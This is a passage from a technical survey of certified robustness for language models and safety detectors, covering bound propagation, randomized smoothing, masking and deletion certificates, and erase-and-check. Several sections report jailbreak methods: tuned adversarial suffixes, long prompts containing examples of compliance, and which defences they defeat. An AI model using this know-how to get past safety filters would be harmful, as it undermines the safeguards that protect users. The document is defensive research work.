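Ataei's method bounds the products jointly instead of one by one. It takes a median of 22 seconds per head, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for CROWN, and it doesn't yet connect one layer to the next.

Normalisation adds a separate problem because it divides by the spread of a token's coordinates. Suppose a token with 768 coordinates moves by at most ρ. The squared coordinate changes then sum to at most ρ², so their average is at most ρ²/768. A verifier that bounds each coordinate separately must allow a squared change of almost ρ² in every coordinate, so its bound on the average is 767 times too large.

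Shi et al., Zhang et al. and Liu et al. avoid this by leaving the division out of normalisation. That is reasonable for small classifiers trained without it, but removing it from a chat model that has already been trained with it would produce a different model. Better bounds for normalisation alone wouldn't solve the problem, because in Ataei's GPT-2 layers, 79% to 92% of the predicted error came from the activation function between the linear layers and from multiplying attention weights by values.

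### Generated tokens become inputs

When a language model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a proof about its answer has to cover every step. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) cites this feedback and the discreteness of tokens as reasons why robustness methods from computer vision transfer poorly to language models.

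Suppose the generator always picks the token with the highest score. For the first output token, the verifier computes a range of possible scores for every entry in the vocabulary. If one token's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other token, the first output token is certain and the verifier can go on to the second. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 127,999 comparisons must hold at each step, while a two-label classifier needs only one.

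If two tokens remain possible at a step, the verifier has to follow both. Two possibilities at each of 50 steps give about 10¹⁵ answers. The verifier could instead put both embeddings in one box, but the box also includes vectors between them and widens all later ranges. If the generator picks tokens at random, almost any token can occur, and the proof has to bound the probability of a bad answer rather than rule one out.

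Even a single pass is harder to analyse in a decoder-only transformer than in an older recurrent network. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* points out that each state in the transformer depends on all earlier states, whereas an LSTM's state depends directly only on the previous one. It makes the analysis manageable by treating attention in a one-layer model as a recurrent calculation.

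Maloyan proposes measuring how much next-token probabilities change, on average, when the input changes slightly. This average can be computed for real generators, but it doesn't rule out a single failing text, so it gives no lower bound on the distance to failure.

### Working with lists of tokens

For a single attention head, Ataei shows that discrete tokens can make the problem easier. Suppose the query is fixed and each position has a list of permitted tokens. A token's score s and its value h, measured in the direction of interest, do not depend on the tokens elsewhere. The head's output can reach a number r exactly when some choice of tokens gives

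Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − r) ≥ 0.

Each position contributes its own term, so the verifier can pick the token with the largest term at every position. It then searches for the largest r that passes the test. With 20 positions and 128,000 possible tokens, each test computes 2.56 million terms, although there are about 10¹⁰² possible texts. If the query token can also change, the calculation has to run once for each possible query token.

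The result is exact and covers changes at all positions at once, without balls or boxes. It doesn't carry over to the next layer, where each vector depends on the whole text. The list of possible vectors in that layer could be as long as the list of texts.

### Networks designed to be provable

Another approach is to train a network that is easy to verify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained convolutional classifiers whose scores change by a limited amount per character edit. Their proofs are stated in whole edits, so there is no ε to convert.

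Convolutions suit this purpose because an edit has only local effects. If a filter reads three neighbouring characters at a time and the network adds up its outputs over the whole text, replacing one character changes at most three of those outputs. Inserting a character shifts everything after it, but removes at most two groups of three characters and adds at most three. The remaining groups contribute the same amount to the sum as before. In a transformer, by contrast, attention lets one edit affect every position.

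The method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches, but its verified accuracy on news articles is only 13.93% under two character edits. Its training constraint also lowers ordinary accuracy, removing much of the performance that makes large models useful.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, changes the architecture in a different way. A state space model reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running state. In Thapliyal's linear version, the update is

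xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ,

where uₜ is the new token's embedding and A and B are learned matrices. If every coordinate of every embedding can move by up to δ, each step multiplies the old uncertainty by A and adds some new uncertainty. Thapliyal's training penalty pushes the largest row sum of A, ignoring minus signs, below 1, so that old uncertainty shrinks.

For a state and embedding with one coordinate each, with B = 1 and δ = 0.1, the state can deviate from its original value by the following amounts:

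| A | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | about 13,800 |

On a dataset of toxic comments, the penalty raised the certified share from 41% to 59%. Thapliyal describes the row-sum condition as the exact boundary between models that can and can't be certified, but this is true only in special cases such as the one-coordinate example. A matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has a row sum of 2, yet multiplying it by itself gives zero, so any disturbance disappears after two updates. The interval calculation isn't generally exact either, because it treats the coordinates of the state as independent even though they depend on the same tokens.

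The proofs also don't cover the two-layer jailbreak detector that Thapliyal tested, and δ is still a distance between embeddings. A simpler detector in the same paper, logistic regression on the averaged token embeddings, performed at least as well. Its substitution distance is easy to compute, although Thapliyal argues that it lacks the formal guarantee of the state space model.

It adds up one contribution per token, like the word-score classifier for "truly great film". For each position, we can find the replacement that lowers the total most, sort these reductions from largest to smallest and count how many are needed to change the label. If any token is allowed as a replacement, some of these edits would make a harmful prompt harmless, and the detector's label should then change. The count would still be a valid lower bound for edits that keep the prompt harmful, because those are a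 subset of all edits.

### Verifying only the last layer

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoided bounding the transformer. They trained three safety detectors, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed only the final step, which turns one vector into a harmfulness score. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each detector and drew a box around the vectors that reached this step.

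The final step computes w·x + b and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Its lowest value in a box with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ is exactly

Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

so checking a box takes one short sum, even for Llama-3.1-8B. Kezins and colleagues rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly and also tried grouping the vectors into clusters with a separate box for each. In every configuration, for all three detectors, they found a point that the detector would classify as safe.

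This is weaker evidence of hidden failures than it may seem, because some of the 10,000 toxic prompts already had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold used. A single box around all the prompts must contain those points, so it was certain to fail the check. Running the detector on the prompts would have revealed the same errors, along with the text that caused them.

Kezins and colleagues can't turn a vector found by the box calculation back into a prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces it, so it gives no upper bound on the distance to failure. A successful check would not have given a lower bound either. It would prove that every prompt whose vector is in the box gets a high score, but not that a prompt's vector stays in the box after small edits. The Llama-3.1-8B detector was the most accurate of the three, but only 23% of new toxic prompts had vectors in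 its single box.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated what share of the probability lies above the detection threshold. At the thresholds that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These figures describe vectors drawn from the fitted distributions, but an attacker can search for prompts whose vectors fall below the threshold.

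## What can be guaranteed by adding random noise to the text?

Randomized smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a text and averages the results. The guarantee is for this average, and it comes from how the noise alters the text. Unlike bound propagation, the method doesn't have to follow the text through every layer, so it works for models of any size or architecture, including BERT and GPT-4o, whose weights are not public.

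### Noisy copies overlap

Let f be a safety detector that returns 1 for a text it judges harmful and 0 for any other text. The noise turns a text x into an altered copy z with probability p(z|x). The smoothed function g is the average of f over these copies:

g(x) = E[f(z)] = Σ f(z) p(z|x), summed over all copies z.

The score g(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that the detector flags. The smoothed detector labels x harmful if g(x) is at least some threshold τ.

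Changing a single token can flip f from 1 to 0. It has less effect on g, because the original and edited texts often produce the same noisy copies. The table compares the noisy copies of "water hot" and "water cold" when the noise masks each word with probability ½. An underscore stands for a masked word.

| Noisy copy | Chance from "water hot" | Chance from "water cold" |
|---|---|---|
| water hot | ¼ | 0 |
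| _ hot | ¼ | 0 |
| water _ | ¼ | ¼ |
| _ _ | ¼ | ¼ |
| water cold | 0 | ¼ |
| _ cold | 0 | ¼ |

Half of the copies hide the changed word, and those copies add the same amount to g for both texts, whatever f returns for them.

### What masking guarantees

Chen and colleagues derive the general bound. Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability β, and an edited text x′ differs from x at d positions. The noise hides all d of these tokens with probability β^d, and the two texts then produce the same copies with the same probabilities. Let s be the share of these copies that f flags, and let u and u′ be the shares it flags among the remaining copies of x and x′. Then

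g(x) = β^d · s + (1 − β^d) · u,

g(x′) = β^d · s + (1 − β^d) · u′.

The difference between u and u′ is at most 1, so

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

The certified radius is therefore the largest d for which β^d ≥ 1 − g(x) + τ.

In the best case, f flags every noisy copy of x, so g(x) = 1 and the guarantee for g(x′) is simply β^d:

| Changed tokens | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
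| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0039 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00098 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.00024 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.000061 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000015 | 0.43 |

With a majority vote (τ = 0.5), neither β = 0.1 nor β = 0.25 certifies even one changed token. Chen and colleagues instead set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a certified radius of 4 for β = 0.1 and 7 for β = 0.25, so the verified bound L is 5 or 8 substitutions. Masking 90% of the tokens certifies six changes under a majority vote, but f then has to classify the prompt from a tenth of its tokens.

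A threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ means that the smoothed detector calls a prompt harmful if f flags about one noisy copy in 22,000. This works only if f almost never flags a noisy copy of a harmless prompt. To check this, Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If f flags none of a prompt's 100,000 copies, the true flag rate for that prompt is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence, and they used this bound as the threshold. Because they chose the threshold on the same prompts, they have no independent estimate of how often the smoothed detector would flag harmless prompts in use.

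The radius also falls quickly when f misses some of the copies. These are the radii for the same threshold:

| g(x) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9999 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |

A large certified radius is much easier to obtain for image classifiers. With Gaussian noise on the pixels, g(x) = 0.6 can be enough under a majority vote. Pixels can change slightly, so two similar images produce nearly the same noisy copies. Because a token is either the same or different, each changed token shrinks the overlap between the two texts' noisy copies by a factor of β.

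Raising β increases the overlap but can lower g(x). If a prompt is harmful only because of two of its words, masking with β = 0.25 hides both in one of every 16 copies on average. A detector that relies only on the visible words then has g(x) ≤ 0.9375, so the radius is at most 1. Chen and colleagues try to recover some of the lost information by using a second model to fill in the masked words before the text is passed to f. The proof still holds because it makes no assumptions about f, so the second model can be treated as part of f.

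### The worst detector that fits the measurement

The masking bound assumes that f flags every masked copy of x in which a changed token is left visible, and no such copy of x′. Real detectors are unlikely to behave this way, but Chen and colleagues show that no proof can give a better bound if it uses only g(x) as information about f.

The argument is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag with items of different weights and values. Each noisy copy z is an item with weight p(z|x) and value p(z|x′). A hypothetical adversary designs the detector by choosing which copies it flags. Their total weight must equal the measured g(x), and the adversary wants their total value, g(x′), to be as small as possible. The best strategy is to take the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first. If the bag held an item with a higher ratio while one with a lower ratio was left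 out, swapping equal weights of the two would lower the total value.

Suppose g("water hot") is ¾. The adversary first takes "water hot" and "_ hot", which have a total weight of ½ and no value, because "water cold" never produces them. The remaining weight of ¼ has to come from the shared copies, which adds a value of ¼. So g("water cold") is ¼, which matches the formula's ¾ − (1 − ½). A detector could give these answers, so any higher guarantee would be false for it.

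A tighter bound requires more information about f. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring g at several texts and requiring the adversary to match all the results. This would rule out many implausible detectors, but a greedy algorithm would no longer solve the problem.

The same argument covers other kinds of noise. Uniform replacement changes each token, with probability β, to another token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Any text can then turn into any other of the same length, so every noisy copy of the adversary's edited text could also have come from the original. If g(x) were exactly 1, f would have to flag every text of that length, and the certified radius would be unlimited.

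Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same g(x), β and τ, uniform replacement certifies at least as large a radius as masking unless β is extremely close to 1. A masked copy can be turned into a uniformly replaced one by filling the gaps with random tokens and occasionally swapping a visible token. This step doesn't use the original text, so it can't make two texts easier to tell apart. But the advantage almost disappears when the vocabulary is large. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two kinds of noise gave the same radius in 11 of 12 settings. In the remaining setting, where β = 0.25 and g(x) = 0.93754, replacement certified two changes and masking certified one, but masking would also have certified two if g(x) had been 0.937546.

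### Estimating the average

A prompt of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible maskings, so nobody can compute g(x) exactly. Evaluators draw N noisy copies of the prompt and find the share that f flags. From this sample, Chen and colleagues compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is at or below the true g(x) with 99% confidence. They don't use the share itself because it could exceed g(x) by chance and produce a false certificate. Replacing g(x) with a lower value never increases the radius, so the certificate is valid whenever the bound is.

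If f flags all N copies, the bound is the value of g for which this would happen one time in a hundred. Solving g^N = 0.01 gives g = 0.01^(1/N). The table shows the resulting radius when τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

| Copies drawn, all flagged | Lower bound on g(x) | Radius, β = 0.1 | Radius, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99954 | 3 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.999954 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999954 | 4 | 7 |

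Chen and colleagues drew a million noisy copies of each prompt. Computing all their certificates, with 50 prompts for each combination of detector and noise, took about two weeks on eight GPUs. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so the chance that at least one of 50 bounds is too high could be about 40%.

Sampling is also necessary when the system is in use. Suppose an attacker changes four tokens of a prompt with g(x) = 1 and β = 0.1. The certificate guarantees only that f flags each noisy copy with probability at least 1 in 10,000, so an operator who draws 100 copies might have a 1% chance of seeing a flagged one. The certificate does not apply if the operator runs f on the prompt without noise, because it is a lower bound on the distance to failure of the smoothed system. Without smoothing, f may fail after a single edit.

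### Noise made of synonyms

Masking certificates cover attacks that change a few tokens to anything. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies classifiers against an attacker who can replace every word in a text, but only with synonyms from a fixed list.

The noise replaces each word with a random draw from a larger set of related words. Two synonyms usually have overlapping sets, so they often produce the same noisy copy. For each word, let q be the smallest overlap between its set and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set's size. Let Q be the product of q over all the words in the text. Then no choice of synonyms can change any label's smoothed score by more than 1 − Q. To guarantee the prediction, the correct label's lead over its nearest rival must exceed twice this amount, because one score may fall while the other rises.

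If ten words each have an overlap of 0.98, Q is 0.82 and the lead has to be above 0.37. With 200 such words, Q would be below 0.02 and no lead could be large enough. The method still works on long reviews because many overlaps are exactly 1. Ye and colleagues build the sets by following chains of synonyms. If a chain connects no more than 100 words, every word in it gets the same set, and swapping one for another doesn't change the noise.

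Larger sets therefore make certification easier, but they also replace words with more distant relatives. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB reviews:

| Maximum set size | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With sets of up to 1,000 words, the smoothed classifier is almost perfectly stable but wrong on a third of the reviews.

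Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews on BERT, for which interval bounds had produced nothing usable. The certified share was much lower on Amazon product reviews, where smoothing a convolutional network certified 24.9% of texts, against 14.0% for the better of two interval methods.

The certificate covers only the listed synonyms. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, also addresses synonym substitution, combining smoothing with clustering and denoising to certify large language models.

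### Masking without a synonym list

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, point out that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. Their method, RanMASK, masks a fixed share of the words, classifies many masked copies and takes a majority vote. If a text has h words and k of them stay visible, the noise hides all d changed words with probability

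C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This plays the same role as β^d. Since a changed word can be anything, the certificate also covers misspellings.

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the news articles against any change of five words, and more than half of the sentences from film reviews against any change of two words. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on the news articles for several masking rates. The last column below adds the probability that the noise hides that many changed words in an article of 40 words, about the average length.

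| Words masked | Accuracy | Reported median certified changes | Chance that all of them are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 40% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 35% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 48% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 50.2% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 57% |

The certificates in the first four rows can't be valid. At a masking rate of 40%, a single changed word stays visible in 60% of the copies. If a classifier gave the wrong label whenever it saw that word, the wrong label would win the majority vote, and the proof doesn't rule out such a classifier.

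The error probably comes from a refinement that Zeng and colleagues added to tighten the bound. The standard proof assumes that the correct label loses the votes of all copies that show a changed word, whereas they subtract only the votes it had among those copies. This is correct, but the number of those votes depends on which words the attacker changes, and they estimate it by random sampling. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large. *MaskPure* reports one certified change for its own variant at a masking rate of only 10%, which raises the same problem.

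The result for five words at a masking rate of 90% is at least possible. It requires the classifier to be right on about 87% of the copies that hide all five words. Masking 90% of the words lowers accuracy by about five points compared with masking 40%. The loss is small for so much masking, presumably because many different words in a news article reveal its topic. Random masking has since spread to other tasks, such as document ranking in *RobustMask* (2025).

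### Deleting tokens to cover every kind of edit

Masking keeps token positions fixed, so its certificates cover only substitutions. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random tokens and closes the gaps, which gives a certificate for Levenshtein distance.

The argument is similar to the one for masking. Suppose an attacker deletes a tokens from x, inserts b new ones and substitutes s. The tokens that the attacker left alone appear in both texts in the same order. If the noise deletes each token with probability β, it removes every edited token from x with probability β^(a+s) and from x′ with probability β^(b+s). In both cases, what remains is a randomly thinned version of the same shared text. Working through the averages as before gives

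g(x′) ≥ β^(b−a) · (g(x) − 1 + β^(a+s)).

Substitutions are the worst case for a given number of edits, and for them the formula reduces to the one for masking. Deletion noise therefore certifies as many edits as masking does for the same β and g(x), and it also covers insertions and deletions. But it leaves no sign of where tokens are missing, which may make the thinned text harder for f to classify and lower g(x).

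### A jailbreak certificate that does not follow from its proof

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply fixed-share masking to the chat model Llama-3-8B. Their method, stratified ablation, always keeps the formatting and system instructions, which the user can't edit, and hides a random selection of the tokens in the user's message. The hidden tokens keep their positions, but the model can't attend to them. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the model on such incomplete prompts. A majority vote over the masked copies of the prompt determines whether the model refuses or complies.

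They call the result "a deterministic certificate of safety" and report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the message visible, but their proof does not support that radius.

Let ρ be the probability that the noise hides every changed token. The attacker can affect the remaining 1 − ρ of the copies. The correct verdict may lose that share of the votes and the wrong one may gain it, so the proof requires a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ). But in the February 2026 version, both the theorem and the algorithm that computes the radii require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. With two possible verdicts, this weaker condition guarantees only that the correct one keeps some votes, not a majority.

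A lead can't exceed 1, so the proof's condition can hold only if ρ is above ½. When 70% of the message is visible, the noise hides a single changed token with probability 0.3, so no certificate is possible for even one changed token. The same is true whenever half or more of the message is visible.

The weaker condition doesn't explain all the radii either. Cheng and colleagues draw 100,000 copies and use a 99.9% confidence bound, so ρ has to exceed 0.000069 even if all the copies agree. With 70% visible, ρ is at most 0.3^d, which is too small once d reaches 8. The table compares the reported radii with the largest each condition could allow for a message of any length. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

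| Share of message visible | Reported median radius | Limit under the weaker condition | Limit under the proof's condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3% |

Only one setting could certify more than one token. It hides most of the message, and the model loses much of its accuracy at such settings.

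A corrected certificate would still depend on random samples, so it would not be deterministic. It would also cover only substitutions within the user's message, although Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker whose edits include insertions and deletions. The certificate would therefore not apply to an appended suffix, which is a series of insertions.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack, which succeeded on 84.2% of prompts against the original model and on 1.2% against the smoothed one. The error in the theorem doesn't affect this result, but failed attacks give no lower bound.

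### Checking the prompt with parts removed

A guarantee for appended text is possible without random noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

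Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends up to d tokens to it. The procedure then checks P itself as one of the versions, so it must flag the longer prompt too. The proof uses no threshold and no assumption about how the filter works. For appended text, the verified bound is L = d + 1, and the defender can choose d.

Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on the original harmful prompts to find the share with this guarantee. Llama 2 flagged 92% of them, and a trained classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, flagged 100%. These shares are the same for every d. A larger d requires more checks and raises the risk of false alarms, since a harmless prompt has to pass every check. With d = 20, the procedure correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

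Chen and colleagues describe erase-and-check as a limiting case of smoothing. The shortened prompts are the noisy copies, and the threshold is so low that one flagged copy is enough to flag the whole prompt. A filter can use such a low threshold because the only error it has to prevent is passing a harmful prompt, since an attacker has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

The cost rises steeply if the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere. The table counts the checks for a received prompt of 40 tokens.

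| Where the attacker may add tokens | Checks, d = 3 | Checks, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Anywhere, separately | 10,701 | about 620 billion |

Kumar and colleagues also tested versions that need less computation. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of attacked prompts, but it has no guarantee because it may skip P itself. None of the versions has a guarantee against substitutions, because removing tokens can't restore a word of P that the attacker has replaced.

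Chen and colleagues object that a large radius for appended text may not be desirable, because a few words at the end can change what the user is asking. Their example is a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". One could reasonably call the whole prompt harmless, but erase-and-check has to flag it because it flags the request without those added words.

The guarantee still holds if the only failure that counts is a harmful prompt passing as safe, since flagging a harmless one can't break the lower bound. But some prompts within the certified radius are harmless, and flagging them is a false alarm. These false alarms matter little in Chen and colleagues' example, since few people would send such a prompt. They would matter more to a moderator who pastes in a threatening message and then asks how to report it. If the question is no longer than d tokens, erase-and-check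 will also test the message alone, and a filter that flags the message will block the moderator's request.

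## How wide is the bracket for chat models and their safety detectors?

Chen and colleagues studied both bounds using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests. For ordinary chat models, their attack shows that the distance to failure is at most 20 token edits, and the only lower bound is 1. For safety detectors that average over random noise, they prove lower bounds of up to about 3 on average but have no upper bound. Neither kind of system has a narrow bracket, and combining the two sets of numbers would not give one.

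### Twenty added tokens

Chen and colleagues' attack swaps 20 tokens at the end of a request and runs every candidate through the whole defended system. When they tuned the suffix on the chat model alone, ignoring the filter in front of it, the success rate after 100 steps was 8% instead of 88%.

This requires white-box access, which *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines as full access to a model's parameters, gradients and architecture. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who can't see the defence. The table shows how often the chat model Vicuna-7B refused, counting a reply as a refusal if it contains one of ten set phrases. In the last column, the attacker uses a long prompt, written without access to the defence, that includes examples of a model complying.

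| Defence | Suffix tuned on the undefended model | Suffix tuned on the defended system | Long prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Filter for improbable text | 98% | 0% | 66% |
| Added examples of refusals | 96% | 0% | 82% |
| Added safety reminder | 86% | 0% | 50% |
| Optimised safety prompt | 86% | 0% | 82% |
| Random masking | 86% | 86% | 30% |
| Random replacement | 92% | 82% | 16% |

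The four defences without randomness did well only when the attacker could not see them. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B gave almost the same result, though one defence on Llama-2 kept a refusal rate of 2%. The randomised defences kept refusal rates between 62% and 88% across the three models. SmoothLLM, which changes random characters instead of tokens, had the lowest rates.

Each successful attack on a defence without randomness gives U(x) = 20. If the model refuses the original request, L(x) is 1, and Chen and colleagues don't prove a higher value.

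### Did the search fail?

The two token-based randomised defences change each token with probability 0.25. A diffusion language model, which is trained to restore corrupted text, then repairs the result before the chat model reads it. A refusal rate above 80% could mean that very few suffixes still work after these changes and repairs, or that the search can't find the ones that do.

The noise makes searching harder. A 20-token suffix gets through the first step unchanged in only about one run in 315, and on average five of its tokens change. One candidate may therefore do better than another because of which tokens the noise hit. Chen and colleagues report that their search did not converge reliably within 1,000 steps. Averaging each candidate over many noisy copies would make the comparison fairer, but a 100-step search against a filter without randomness took 11 minutes per request. With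 100 copies per candidate, it would take about 18 hours.

Tuning attacks on the defended model also helped surprisingly little. With random masking, Vicuna refused 86% of the time whether or not the attacker had tuned the suffix on the defended system. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar result for SmoothLLM, where attacks tuned on the defended model were no stronger than attacks tuned on an undefended one. These results don't show whether access to the defended model was useless or the search failed to exploit it.

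The last column of the table supports the second explanation. The long prompt cut refusals to 16% with random replacement, compared with 82% after the full-access attack. That prompt is much longer than 20 tokens, so the result doesn't prove that a failure exists within 20, but it shows that a high refusal rate under one search is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. But some of these successes may not be real failures. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the repair step changed "hack into" to "log into", and the chat model answered the harmless question, which a judge that looks for refusal phrases counts as a successful attack.

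There is some evidence on the other side. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that optimised attack strings tend to stop working when their surface form is altered, so random changes probably do stop many of them.

Chen and colleagues also offer a weaker argument for a failed search. A 20-token suffix can make a request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse, and a detector should then label the text safe. But the refusal rates come from chat models, and a chat model that follows this suffix will refuse, which counts as a success for the defence.

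Even a successful suffix gives a less definite upper bound here, because it may fail on the next run. Xu and colleagues criticise evaluations for overlooking this kind of instability when they report only a success rate.

### What the certified radii count

The lower bounds are for detectors. Chen and colleagues build a detector by instructing a chat model to answer only "Safe" or "Unsafe", and to choose "Safe" when a request is unclear. They smooth this detector with the same kinds of noise and repair step. The table gives the average certified radius over the 50 requests when noise can affect the whole request.

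| Model used as detector | Random masking | Random replacement | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 tokens | 1.02 tokens | 2.25 characters |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 tokens | 1.86 tokens | 3.24 characters |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 tokens | 1.54 tokens | 3.16 characters |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 tokens | 2.02 tokens | 3.84 characters |

The 2.02 for GPT-4o is the average number of tokens that an attacker can replace, anywhere in the request and with any other tokens, without changing the smoothed detector's verdict. Changing the verdict takes at least one more replacement, so the verified bound L averages 3.02 substitutions. Like other substitution certificates, this bound doesn't cover an added suffix. The larger numbers for SmoothLLM are in characters, and 3.84 characters can be less than one word.

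Chen and colleagues get a much larger radius, 6.41, for the Llama-3-8B detector in a second setting. They add 20 copies of a padding string to the end of the request and apply random replacement to everything after the first ten tokens. The certificate covers an attacker who replaces tokens in this region, which includes the rest of the request as well as the padding. In the abstract of their October 2025 version, they called 6.41 an average suffix length. They correct this in the latest revision, stating that the number does not certify the length of an arbitrary suffix.

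Much of the increase comes from protecting the first ten tokens. AdvBench requests are short, so those tokens often contain a large part of the request. The next table compares the two settings for the Llama-3-8B detector with random masking.

| Probability of masking a token, β | Radius, noise everywhere | Radius, first ten tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 6.57 |
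| 0.5 | 0.94 | 12.35 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

More masking shrinks the radius when any token can be masked, because it hides the words that make a request harmful, but it increases the radius when the first ten tokens are protected. At β = 1, the detector receives only the first ten tokens, so changes to later tokens cannot affect its output and the radius is infinite. The detector therefore ignores most of what an attacker could write, along with anything a harmless user adds after the tenth token.

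### A ceiling set by meaning

Large radii aren't always desirable, because a few edits can make a harmful request harmless. For example, "How do I poison and kill a dog?" is still harmful after "poison" is replaced with "feed", but replacing "kill" with "walk" as well gives the harmless "How do I feed and walk a dog?" A correct detector must change its verdict within these two edits, so its certified radius is at most 1. In general, if removing K key words makes a request harmless, a correct detector's certified radius for that request is at most K − 1.

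Chen and colleagues marked the key words in each of the 50 requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's 2.02 therefore looks close to the best possible.

However, K is the smallest number of words that must change to make a request safe, and a person marking words can miss a smaller set, just as an attack can miss a nearer failure. In the example, replacing "dog" with "weed" is enough, so K is 1 and the ceiling is 0. Chen and colleagues' own illustration of K = 2 has the same problem. The request is unsafe only if it contains both a harmful action and a target, so removing either one makes it safe. If they marked the 50 requests the same way, 2.12 is too high. They did the marking themselves and did not collect a second set of annotations to compare.

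One of their certificates exceeds the ceiling. When GPT-4o replaced the diffusion model for restoring masked text, the Llama-3-8B detector's average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from the remaining words, so the detector may keep flagging a text after its harmful words are gone. If the annotation is right, some of the texts this certificate covers are harmless, and flagging them is a false alarm.

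The ceiling is also not an upper bound on the distance to failure, because a detector that passes "How do I feed and walk a dog?" has made no mistake. A perfect detector would have an infinite distance to failure, yet a proof that it flags every text within r edits could never go beyond r = K − 1. The small gap between 2.02 and 2.12 suggests that this type of proof has little room to improve for short requests. The gap doesn't measure the distance to the nearest harmful request that the detector would miss.

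### How much depends on the threshold

All these radii use the very low threshold τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii at higher thresholds for the detectors based on Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o, with β = 0.1. The last column below applies the masking formula to an ideal detector that flags all of a million copies.

| Threshold τ | Average radius, masking | Average radius, replacement | Highest possible, masking |
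|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.39 | 1.37 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

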